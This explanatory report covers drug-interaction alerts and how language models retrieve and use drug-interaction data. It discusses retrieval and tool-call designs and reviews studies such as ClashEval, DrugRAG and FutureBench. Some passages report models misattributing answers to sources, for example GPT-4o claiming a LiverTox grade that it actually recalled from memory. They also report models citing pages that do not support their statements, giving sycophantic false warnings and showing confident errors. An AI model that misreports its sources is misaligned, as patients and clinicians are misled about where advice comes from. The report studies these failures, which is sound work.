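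The researchers tested HELIOT on 1,000 invented cases. It interrupted in 45.5% of them, gave a quiet warning in 14.9% and stayed silent in the rest. The researchers calculate that this would be half as many interruptions as a traditional system produces. HELIOT sorted nearly all the cases correctly, with an average F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

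HELIOT's test concerned allergies and other adverse reactions, so it doesn't show how well a language model would filter interaction alerts. The test's invented notes are also likely to be clearer than real ones, which may mention a reaction in a single sentence written years ago. De Vito and colleagues say they still need to validate the system on real clinical data. A safety test would have to check the alerts the model hides as closely as those it displays.

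The 2026 evaluation of software that combined rules with machine learning used real prescriptions. Its results suggest that filters can make warnings more relevant, even if most warnings still aren't a reason to change treatment.

### Evidence on injuries and deaths

Only 11 of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Two of the seven were randomised trials, including the Dutch trial, in which patients spent less time in intensive care. According to Bakker's thesis, staff also monitored risky combinations better. A shorter stay is encouraging, but it is only an indirect sign of safety because it can change for reasons unrelated to drug injuries.

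The other was a Canadian trial, apparently the one with 81 family doctors, that lowered the estimated risk of injury. The trial was not specifically about interaction alerts, and its result does not show how many falls or fractures were prevented.

The five non-randomised studies reported fewer serious drug injuries, shorter hospital stays, fewer falls, less kidney damage and less disturbance of heart rhythm. Bates and colleagues, who reported the fewer serious drug injuries in 1999, tested a whole computerised ordering system. Bell and colleagues class its interaction alerts as having had no effect on prescribing, so other parts of the system probably caused the reduction in injuries.

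Alerts can also do harm. In one study, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment, though the researchers still considered the rate acceptable.

The benefits reported in the review did not include fewer deaths, and none of the randomised trials described here showed that interaction alerts reduced the number of patients injured. There is fairly good evidence that better-designed warnings change prescriptions, but the evidence that they prevent harm is still mostly indirect.

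Proof is lacking partly because the harms are rare. In the Ontario study, the antibiotics raised statin users' admissions for rhabdomyolysis from about 2 to about 4 in 10,000. Even if an alert removed all of that extra risk, the usual sample-size formula gives about 118,000 patients in each group, all of whom would otherwise have taken both drugs, for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. No hospital could run such a trial for one pair of drugs, so researchers have to combine many interactions or settle for more common outcomes such as changed orders.

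## Language models that look answers up

Hospital software checks for drug interactions every time a doctor enters an order. An AI assistant checks only if its developer has made the search automatic or the model requests one, and the model then has to turn the results into an answer. Developers mostly use two designs. In retrieval, software finds passages that resemble the question and gives them to the model. In a structured tool call, the model sends a request to a database and receives a record.

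### Retrieval by similarity

Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for questions about liver damage from medicines, described in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*. The system uses LiverTox, a reference that the US National Institutes of Health curates. They cut LiverTox's 1,343 drug files into 8,759 passages of about 1,500 characters each. BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, then converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists.

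When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and measures its cosine similarity to the passages:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The product q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows you get by drawing each list as an arrow. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to a passage at (4, 3), and 0 to a passage at (4, −3).

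The LiverTox system adjusts these scores to favour the relevant drug and the most useful sections. If it recognises a drug's name in the question, it searches only that drug's file. It puts the five best passages into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them.

Suppose a similar system held interaction records, and the woman who takes Zocor asked it about clarithromycin. The right passage would contain advice to pause simvastatin, the drug in Zocor. But a passage recommending a lower dose of atorvastatin with clarithromycin would contain almost the same words and might score higher, especially if the system failed to connect Zocor with simvastatin. If the model applied that advice to simvastatin, its answer would allow a combination that the FDA label rules out.

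A similarity search also returns its best matches when none of them is relevant, unless the developer sets a minimum score. If the collection contained nothing about her two drugs, the model could still receive five passages about other antibiotics and other statins, and it would have to detect that they don't answer the question.

### A structured tool call

A tool comes with a short description that tells the model what the tool does and what information it needs. Glama's *check-drug-interactions*, an entry in a directory of tools for AI models, describes a very simple one with two required fields, "First drug name" and "Second drug name". A tool of this kind with a good database behind it would handle the woman's question in five steps:

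1. The model reads her question and the tool's description, and requests a lookup.
2. It fills in the two fields, ideally with "simvastatin" and "clarithromycin".
3. The software matches each name to a standard code and looks up the pair.
4. The database returns a record with separate fields for severity, mechanism and advice.
5. The model turns the record into an answer.

Many new tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and software. Without a standard, developers have to build a separate connection for every tool (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). MCP covers how a model sends a request but doesn't ensure that it sends one. Artera's *MCP Explained* (2026), a conversation with Josh Young of First Databank, describes the protocol as "shifting tool-use decisions to the agent itself", where an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out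 its own steps. The woman's assistant could therefore answer from memory even with an excellent database connected.

### Where a lookup can fail

| Step | What can go wrong with clarithromycin and simvastatin |
|---|---|
| Deciding to look | The model recalls something about the pair and answers from memory |
| Listing the medicines | The woman mentions only the antibiotic, or the model leaves the statin out of its request |
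| Matching names | The software doesn't recognise "Zocor" and finds no record |
| Choosing the query | The model asks about clarithromycin alone, or about statins in general |
| Reading the reply | The model treats an empty reply as proof of safety, or applies advice meant for atorvastatin |

In most tests of these systems, the software searches for every question, so the tests measure how much a source helps once the model has it, but not whether the model would choose to look. A product that leaves that choice to the model will gain less. If a source would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the model consults it for only half the questions, accuracy would be about 80%. It would be lower if the model skipped the lookup mainly when it was confident and wrong.

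A model is more likely to miss a check when the list of medicines is long. A tool that accepts two names at a time needs 45 calls to cover every pair among ten medicines. If a model made each call 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all 45 in 64% of cases (0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64). The model could save time by checking only the pairs that look risky, but it would have to pick them from memory, so it would tend to skip the interactions it didn't know about.

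Glama also lists a tool that takes up to eight drugs and checks every pair itself. It converts brand names to generic names and then to RxNorm codes. The same limit kept one of the Zurich checkers from screening 42 of 100 inpatients, so eight is too few for many patients. A model that split ten medicines into two groups of five would check only 20 of the 45 pairs, and it might then report finding no interactions.

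Drug names are a common enough problem that *TxAgent* (2025), which presents an AI agent for questions about treatment, tests for them separately. One version of its questions uses brand names, another uses generic names, and a third replaces the name with a description of the drug. In the third version, the model must identify the drug as well as answer the question, which guards against right answers based on the wrong drug.

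*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't rely on the model's memory for several of these steps. DrugClaw uses a table of synonyms, so that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same record. It then plans which of 57 drug-data tools to query, leaving out any that aren't working. If the evidence still seems insufficient, it searches the web, so some answers may rest on a web page rather than an official record. Wang and colleagues write that other systems with many tools often skip the official source and cite whichever page the search returns first.

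On the researchers' own benchmark, DrugClaw scored 0.918 for citing primary sources, about ten points above the next-best system. The benchmark probably favoured DrugClaw, because the researchers drew the 3,772 correct answers from nine databases using the same kind of queries that DrugClaw sends. None of the nine databases specialises in drug interactions.

### How much a source helps

The largest reported gain on drug interactions comes from *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The system it describes, DrugGPT, uses three language models. One identifies the information the question requires, another collects it from Drugs.com, the NHS website and PubMed (an index of medical research), and the third writes an answer using only what the second found.

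The researchers asked for yes-or-no answers on 1,000 drug pairs, half of which interact. DrugGPT got 97.1% right, GPT-4 62.8% and an older version of ChatGPT 40.2%. ChatGPT is the closest comparison to DrugGPT without its sources, because both use a model of the same type and size. But always answering "yes" would have scored 50%, so some of ChatGPT's errors may have come from difficulty with the test's format as well as with the pharmacology.

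The test also has the answer-key problem, because the researchers used Drugs.com's checker to confirm that the 500 harmless pairs don't interact, and DrugGPT draws on Drugs.com. In another test, on interactions with a COVID-19 vaccine, all 200 correct answers came from Drugs.com. DrugGPT scored 93.5% and GPT-4 56.5%. These results show that DrugGPT can find and repeat information from Drugs.com, which is useful, but they can't show that the information is right. DrugGPT also needs a fairly complete source. With a tenth of its reference material, it did only about as well on interactions as GPT-4 did from memory.

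Rao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-4o with and without the LiverTox passages. Three liver specialists rated its answers to 25 questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them.

| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| With LiverTox passages | 4.58 | 4.26 |
| From memory | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| From memory, with an instruction to use only LiverTox | 3.24 | 3.36 |

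Telling GPT-4o to use LiverTox didn't help, since the model had no access to the database and could only recall it. Scores were lower with the instruction, but the difference could be due to chance. LiverTox grades drugs by how likely they are to cause liver injury, and it gives the epilepsy drug phenytoin an A, the grade for a well-known cause. Without the instruction, GPT-4o gave phenytoin a D. With it, the model gave a C "according to the LiverTox database", so a user would have had no way to tell that the answer came from memory.

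With the passages, Mistral-7B, a far smaller model, scored 3.78 for accuracy, slightly above GPT-4o without them. But the specialists used LiverTox as their standard and counted statements that were not in it as hallucinations, so a true statement from another source would have counted against the models that worked from memory.

### Sources that spoil right answers

Looking answers up can improve accuracy on average while still turning some right answers wrong. In *DrugRAG*, Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025) counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong on 141 multiple-choice questions from a website that prepares pharmacists for their licensing exam. Their software adds at most 200 words of drug information to each question.

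| Model | Alone | With DrugRAG | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 42 | 10 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 30 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 35 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 28 | 15 |

The gains were statistically significant only for the three smaller models. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered about 102 questions correctly without the added information, but got 25 of those wrong with it. The added information may not have caused all of these changes, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

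Kazemzadeh and colleagues didn't try DrugRAG on GPT-5, which scored 92% alone, with about 130 answers right and only 11 wrong. If the extra text had spoiled right answers at the rate it did for Gemini 3 Pro (about 14%), GPT-5 would have lost about 18, more than the 11 it could have gained. A stronger model may be better at ignoring unhelpful text, but someone would have to test that.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of a database. OpenAI's o3 model chose the search terms, and o3 scored 89% on the exam by itself. Another AI product, Medical Chat, then wrote the summary of the evidence. The five models may have benefited from this help as much as from the underlying sources.

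*Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2025) reports a similar pattern with structured queries. Joy and Su's software sends standard codes for a drug and a disease to a service that combines 61 biomedical sources, then converts the returned records into short sentences for the model. On 798 questions about which gene matters most to how a drug treats a disease, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 51% to 75.8%, and the larger GPT-4o's rose from 69.8% to 78.6%. The published counts imply that each model also got roughly 50 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the software. The researchers had already matched the names in the questions to codes, so the software couldn't fail at that step.

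In both studies the weaker models tended to gain more, since the source supplied more information they lacked. A strong model can still gain a lot when the right answer depends on someone's decision. *Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-Chat on potassium replacement, where a dosing error can stop a patient's heart. A panel of clinicians wrote dosing rules and 20 cases, and the model answered each case three times with the rules and three times without. The rules raised its accuracy from 45% to 65% and cut its errors from 165 to 104.

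The researchers put the rules directly into the prompt, so failed searches or unmatched names couldn't cause errors. The model still got about a third of its answers wrong, most often on the dose and on what else to do for the patient. It expressed high confidence in every response. Some of these errors were matters of opinion, though. When 54 other clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed with the recommended treatment only 67% of the time.

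Even a strong model may therefore need to look up severity ratings, as well as facts that appear after its training ends. Zhou and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 both scored below 65% on questions about 213 drugs that DrugBank had added since the models were trained.

Comparisons between different products are weaker evidence of a source's effect. Sivakumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, checked the medicines of 39 patients against the BNF. Katana AI, a specialised medical model, reported 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were accurate. The figure was 85.9% for pharmacists and much lower for ChatGPT. Katana AI's higher accuracy may come from its pharmacological sources, its instructions or the model itself. The 93.6% also doesn't measure how many interactions it missed.

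### When web search made GPT-4o worse

Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, tested whether searching the web helps a model find drug interactions. In the summer of 2025 they gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six medicines, each with at most one interacting pair according to Lexicomp. The model had to name the pair or answer "No interaction". It answered each list five times from memory, and a version allowed one web search answered each list another five times.

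Average accuracy across all the lists rose from 54.7% to 69.2%, but the benefit depended entirely on whether the list contained an interaction:

| Lexicomp rating | Lists | Median correct, memory | Median correct, web search | Right all five times, memory | Right all five times, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: monitor | 30 | 0% | 100% | 7 | 19 |
| D: consider a change | 23 | 80% | 100% | 10 | 20 |
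| X: avoid | 6 | 40% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 100% | 40% | 15 | 2 |

With web search, GPT-4o gave a false warning on all five tries for 9 of the 24 harmless lists, compared with only one list when it answered from memory.

Henry and colleagues suggest that one cause may be sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give the answer the user seems to want. A question about whether an interaction is present may lead the model to report one. But the researchers asked the same question with and without search, so the wording can't fully explain why searching made things worse. The search results may be part of the reason. People seldom write web pages about drugs that don't interact, so a search for almost any two medicines is likely to turn up something worrying. Some of the false warnings may also have come from sources that list interactions Lexicomp leaves out.

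The mix of lists made web search look better than it might in ordinary use. When GPT-4o searched, it was right all five times on 43 of the 59 lists with an interaction, compared with 18 from memory. On the 24 lists without one, it was right all five times on 2 when it searched and 15 from memory. At those rates, searching gets more lists right all five times only if more than about 56% of them contain an interaction, and 71% did in the test. The share could be far lower among people who ask an assistant about two or three medicines.

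This calculation treats a false warning and a missed interaction as equally bad. Someone who cared mainly about catching dangerous combinations would still prefer the search, because GPT-4o did better with it on all three kinds of interaction. But the result for the most dangerous kind comes from only six lists and could be due to chance.

The study didn't test lookups in a curated database. Lexicomp was the answer key, so it would have got every list right. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may search more carefully. But the results are a reason to test assistants on harmless combinations, which several of the studies of models working from memory didn't include.

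### Products that connect models to drug data

Researchers can't always use the databases that hospitals rely on. Kazemzadeh and colleagues, for example, ruled out Lexicomp because access to it is restricted. They found that the open sources they considered were incomplete, hard to turn into clinical advice or designed for other purposes.

Database publishers have begun to sell direct connections for AI products. First Databank made its MCP server, MedProof, generally available on March 31, 2026 (Shree, 2026, *FDB Just Launched the First MCP Server for Medication Decisions*). The company sells the server to health software developers, whose AI agents can use it to access First Databank's drug database, including its data on interactions. One early adopter is Artera, whose patient communication platform serves more than 100 million people (Pennic, 2026, *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground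 AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*). Patients could therefore receive answers based on First Databank's records without having heard of the company.

The same article says the server nearly eliminates the risk that a model will invent an interaction or a dose, but gives no test results to support this. An agent that never calls the server could still invent one. In a press release carried by MEXC, First Databank describes the information as "patient-specific". The server could avoid many false alerts if it takes a patient's kidney function and test results into account, and if the agent has those facts and sends them.

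Wolters Kluwer offers a competing server for Medi-Span, the database that contained every interaction in the simulated hospital orders. Wolters Kluwer (2026) promotes it as a way to give agents expert-curated content. HLTH (2026) lists interaction screening among the first uses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows*, the company first opened the server to "innovation partners and early adopters". The hospitals that installed Medi-Span lost some of its warnings, and an agent could too.

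OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to public sources instead. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), an announcement from September, introduces a plugin for nine official sources. It names five of them:

| Source | What it provides |
|---|---|
| RxNorm | Standard names and codes for medicines |
| DailyMed | Drug labels |
| PubMed | Medical research |
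| ClinicalTrials.gov | Records of clinical trials |
| CMS Coverage | Rules on what US public health insurance covers |

None of these is an interaction database, but the plugin could still answer the woman's question, because RxNorm can match Zocor to simvastatin and the Zocor label on DailyMed rules out the combination. Where labels are vague or contradictory, ChatGPT would have to assess the interaction itself, as a database's editors do, with no severity rating to guide it.

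The plugin is available to organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT for Healthcare and to eligible American clinicians with individual accounts, but the announcement doesn't offer it to ordinary users. Healthcare organisations can also connect ChatGPT to patients' records in Epic, a widely used record system. This should help with listing the medicines, since the model could read a patient's prescriptions instead of relying on what someone remembers to type. It won't help if the record is incomplete.

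OpenAI reports two evaluations by physicians. In the first, physicians judged answers based on patient records to be safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. The tasks included medicine reviews, but the announcement gives no separate figure for these. In the second, physicians reviewed hundreds of answers based on five connected data sources and rated the accuracy of more than 93% of the answers for each source "good" or better. OpenAI doesn't report how ChatGPT would have done on the same questions without the sources, how often it failed to consult them, or how it handled drug interactions.

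## When the answer departs from its source

An assistant that finds the right record still has to turn it into an answer. The fifth premise is that it does this faithfully, meaning the answer accurately reports what the source contains. A faithful answer can still be false if it repeats a mistake in the source.

Suppose an assistant tells the woman who takes Zocor that she can take clarithromycin if she lowers her dose of simvastatin. This bad advice could arise in three ways. The model may misreport the correct advice in the record, which is to pause simvastatin. It may repeat wrong advice that the editors entered. Or it may apply the correct advice for atorvastatin to simvastatin.

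She would hear the same sentence each time, but the remedies differ. Comparing the answer with the record would expose the misreporting but not the editors' mistake, because in that case the answer and the record would match. It would expose the mix-up of statins only if it included checking that the record was about her drug.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, recommends asking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it suits the user's situation. A link beside an answer often shows only that the source exists.

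### Errors in a clinical search tool

OpenEvidence is an AI search tool that answers clinicians' questions using medical literature. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it on questions about medicines. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes two of the problems they found. OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

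In the miscarriage answer, the source answers a different question. The dosing error is harder to classify because a wrong dose can come from misreading a correct page, copying an incorrect one or relying on model memory. A reader has to open the source to tell which happened.

WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin, reports that the team ran specific queries and found inaccuracies in both the answers and the tool's summaries of its sources. One wrong answer, such as a dangerous dose, is enough to prove that a type of error occurs, but hand-picked queries can't show how often it occurs, because researchers don't choose questions in the same proportions as ordinary users.

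Other small studies have been more favourable. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions, and about 88% of the 80 evaluations rated the results completely or almost entirely accurate. The raters also wrote the study. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a comparison on 30 questions that pharmacists had already answered. OpenEvidence averaged 17.8 points out of 25, ahead of ChatGPT's 15.7, but the pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher.

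The same article describes a test of dosing advice for long-acting antipsychotic injections, in which OpenEvidence scored 95% and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence got one query wrong, which implies about 20 queries. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 25%, so even a good result on a test this small is weak evidence of how often serious mistakes reach doctors.

The tool can also give different answers to the same question on different days or accounts, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product. When the reviewers repeated a question a month later, the response included ten new references. A pharmacist might therefore be unable to reproduce the dosing error, and a doctor who repeats a question might get a wrong answer after a correct one.

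### Whether citations support the answer

Researchers at Stanford measured misreporting on a much larger scale with a system called SourceCheckup. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate medical statements.
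4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source contains the evidence for it.

Three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources to check GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4's judgements matched the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covered seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers included something the cited sources did not support, and sometimes the sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

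These two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. The answers that doctors checked in 2024 contained between four and five statements on average. If every statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 19% of answers of that length would be fully supported (0.7⁴·⁶ ≈ 0.19), but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. Unless its answers were much shorter than average, others must have contained several unsupported statements.

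An unsupported statement may still be true, because the model may have produced a correct fact from memory and linked to a page that doesn't mention it. SourceCheckup therefore measures how far a reader can verify an answer, not the rate of medical errors. The models it tested also chose their own sources and are now old, so the results may not hold for a current model that reads a single database record.

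People misreport sources too. *Written drug promotion from pharmaceutical companies to general practitioners* checked the claims that drug companies sent to Norwegian doctors. In 2004, 25% of the 261 claims were inaccurate, false or absent from the cited references. In 2023–24, the share fell to 8% of 78 claims. The writers had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and the categories differ from SourceCheckup's, but the later figure gives some idea of the error rate careful writers can achieve.

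Models also make mistakes when they are given the correct page. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked models 249 questions about drug doses and gave them a page with the answer to each. GPT-4o got 86% right. Adding four more pages on similar subjects lowered its accuracy to 82% and Claude Opus's from 83% to 72%.

Questions about people's names were much easier, and GPT-4o answered 99% of them correctly when given the correct page. A drug page may list different doses for different conditions, ages and forms of the medicine, so a model can easily pick the wrong number. Some of the questions may also have been ambiguous, since GPT-4o wrote them and checked their quality.

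*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes splitting a long answer into individual claims and comparing each with the source. A drug interaction record allows a simpler safeguard because it stores severity and advice in separate fields. Software can copy these fields into the answer word for word, so the model only has to write the explanation around them. This prevents the model from changing the advice, but it doesn't ensure that the advice suits the patient.

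### Applying a sound rule to the wrong patient

A model may know a rule and still miss the detail that makes it apply. For example, the Zurich experts supported a limit of 10 mg of simvastatin in severe kidney disease. An assistant should apply that limit to a patient with severe kidney disease but not to an otherwise identical patient with healthy kidneys.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on this kind of change. The models averaged 63.6% on questions that required following a guideline. When the researchers changed patient information so that a rule started or stopped applying, the average fell to 45.1%, and every model did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the changes best but solved only 48.3% of the linked pairs of questions.

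Models with extra medical training scored higher overall but had the same weakness. The researchers suggest that such training may strengthen familiar associations between drugs and dangers without teaching a model a rule's thresholds and exceptions. The model would then be prone to give patients true warnings that don't apply to them. This is another source of false alerts, and a link to the guideline would make those alerts look more credible.

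### Legal research tools and vetted cases

Lawyers also depend on collections that publishers maintain, and their experience shows that an answer drawn from a good collection can still be poor. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI tools that retrieve legal material before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed that its method avoids hallucinations.

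In *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered Stanford study, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these claims for Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That was less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but far more often than the publishers had promised.

The error rates describe products from 2024, and even for those products they may not apply to drug interactions. A court ruling is a long argument, and a lawyer has to decide whether it governs a new dispute. The ruling may come from another jurisdiction, or a later court may have overturned it. An interaction record already states the editors' conclusion, so a model has less to interpret. An assistant that answers from drug labels or journal articles has more to interpret, which makes its task closer to the lawyer's.

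### When the source is wrong

A model that follows its source exactly will not misreport it, but will repeat every mistake in it. *ClashEval* tested whether models could tell when to follow a document, using 1,294 questions on subjects including drug doses, sports records, news and places. The researchers altered the answers in the documents and compared each model's response with the one it gave from memory. For doses, they made ten altered versions of each page, with figures ranging from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

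The table shows what four of the six models did across all subjects when only the memory or only the document was right.

| Model | Followed a wrong document although its memory was right | Kept a wrong memory although the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |

The four models rarely ignored a correct document, but they differed greatly in how often they followed a wrong one. GPT-4o was among the strongest general models of the time but followed wrong documents more often than Claude Opus, so general ability was a poor guide to how a model would handle a bad source.

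Models were less likely to repeat an altered value the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. When the page gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, which was still wrong.

This pattern offers little protection against the errors that editors are likely to make. Both a proofreader and a model might detect a mistaken recommendation of 300 mg, but a severity rating that is one level too low looks like any other rating.

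Models were also less likely to follow the document when they assigned a higher probability to their own answer, by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that probability, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the model's answers with and without the document. They ranked its confidence in each answer relative to its usual confidence in that setting, and kept the higher-ranked answer. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30% to 11% of cases, while errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2% to 8.5%. The trade looked favourable because the accuracy score gave equal weight to cases where the document was wrong and cases where the memory was wrong. It would look less favourable with a good database, where wrong records would be much rarer.

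### Newer models and the effect of instructions

The models in *ClashEval* are now outdated, but newer ones have the same difficulty. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, on 3,629 questions about news events. Each question came with one passage that supported the right answer, one that supported a false answer and one that was inconclusive. The models also answered without any passage, which showed what they already knew.

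The researchers compared two main instructions. "Baseline" let a model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it believed correct when the two conflicted. "Verify" told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline to answer.

| Model and events | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Right answer from a true passage, Baseline | Right answer from a true passage, Verify |
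|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before its knowledge cutoff | 43% | 75% | 92% | 63% |
| o4-mini, before its knowledge cutoff | 34% | 87% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, after its knowledge cutoff | 92% | 91% | 87% | 78% |
| o4-mini, after its knowledge cutoff | 81% | 94% | 86% | 84% |

On events the models could have learned about in training, "Verify" led them to adopt more false answers, the opposite of its apparent purpose. They also gave fewer right answers when the passage was true, mostly because they declined to answer. Under "Baseline", GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly with both the true and the false passage. On 186 of those questions, under "Verify", it accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one.

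"Verify" asked for a check but also gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge, and a further comparison suggests that the priority, rather than the check, led models to adopt false answers. On 902 recent questions, models adopted false answers more often when the passage was given priority without a check, and less often once the check was added. Another instruction warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. On the older events, it restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that models had lost under "Verify", with almost no effect on accuracy when the passage was true. A developer who writes "check the database and answer from it" may therefore be giving the database priority over the model's knowledge without meaning to.

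The results for events after GPT-5.1's cutoff matter more for rarely discussed drugs. GPT-5.1 adopted 92% of the false answers about these events because it knew little that could contradict the passage. A model that has never learned about a pair of drugs is in the same position. It can correct a database mainly on well-known facts, which it least needs to look up.

*FutureBench* used invented news reports, and a model may rely more or less on a severity rating in a database than on a news story. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical evidence. They took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged from the altered trials whether the treatment worked better than the alternative.

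The models mostly accepted the evidence, even when it reported benefits from heroin or mustard gas. One suggested that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, absorbable material. Instructing the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Each model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered trials than for the originals.

The models can reasonably be defended, since the questions asked what the given studies showed and a model that reported their results was doing as asked. Mo and colleagues agree that models should usually stick to the evidence they receive, but say it is unclear where the limit should lie. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together, however, wants to know what is true, and would expect an assistant to point out an absurd record.

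### Four policies for one wrong record

Suppose the editors of an interaction database accidentally paste the advice for atorvastatin into the record for simvastatin. The record now recommends taking no more than 20 mg of simvastatin a day with clarithromycin. Simvastatin's label rules out the combination, and the assistant's model learned this in training. The developer could have instructed the model to follow the record, use its own answer instead, show both answers or refer the question to a person.

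Following the record gives the woman dangerous advice and overruling it gives her the right advice, but the developer has to choose a policy before knowing which records are wrong. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions that each have two possible answers, 1% of records are wrong, and the model's memory is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the database. The record and the model's memory then conflict on 108 questions. The record is right on 99 of these and the memory on nine. On one more question both are wrong and give the same answer, so checking for conflicts can't catch the mistake.

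| Policy | What the woman hears | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the record | Take both, with 20 mg of simvastatin or less | 10 |
| Overrule it from memory | Pause simvastatin during the antibiotic course | 100 |
| Show both | The two pieces of advice and where each came from | 1, plus the conflicts that users settle wrongly |
| Escalate | Ask a pharmacist before taking the first tablet | 1, plus the conflicts that pharmacists settle wrongly |

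A model could instead override the record only when it is confident. At the rates in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o would correct about three of the nine wrong records but replace about four correct ones with wrong answers. Claude Opus would correct about five and also introduce about four errors. The confidence adjustment that improved GPT-4o's score made it about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer from memory. With that adjustment, it would introduce roughly 16 errors here, more than the nine it could correct.

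These results depend on the assumed error rates. If a model behaved like GPT-4o, overruling the records would start to help once more than about 1.4% of them were wrong. A newer model with a more accurate memory would spoil fewer answers. But *ClashEval* included absurd values that were easy to reject, so a model might correct fewer of the subtle errors in a real database.

Showing both answers is honest, but it leaves the choice to users, who may be less able to make it. If they chose at random, they would get 54 of the 108 conflicts wrong. If they always trusted the database, they would get nine wrong, which is no better than having the model always obey it. Showing both answers helps only users who can recognise a wrong record, such as a pharmacist, or a patient who calls one.

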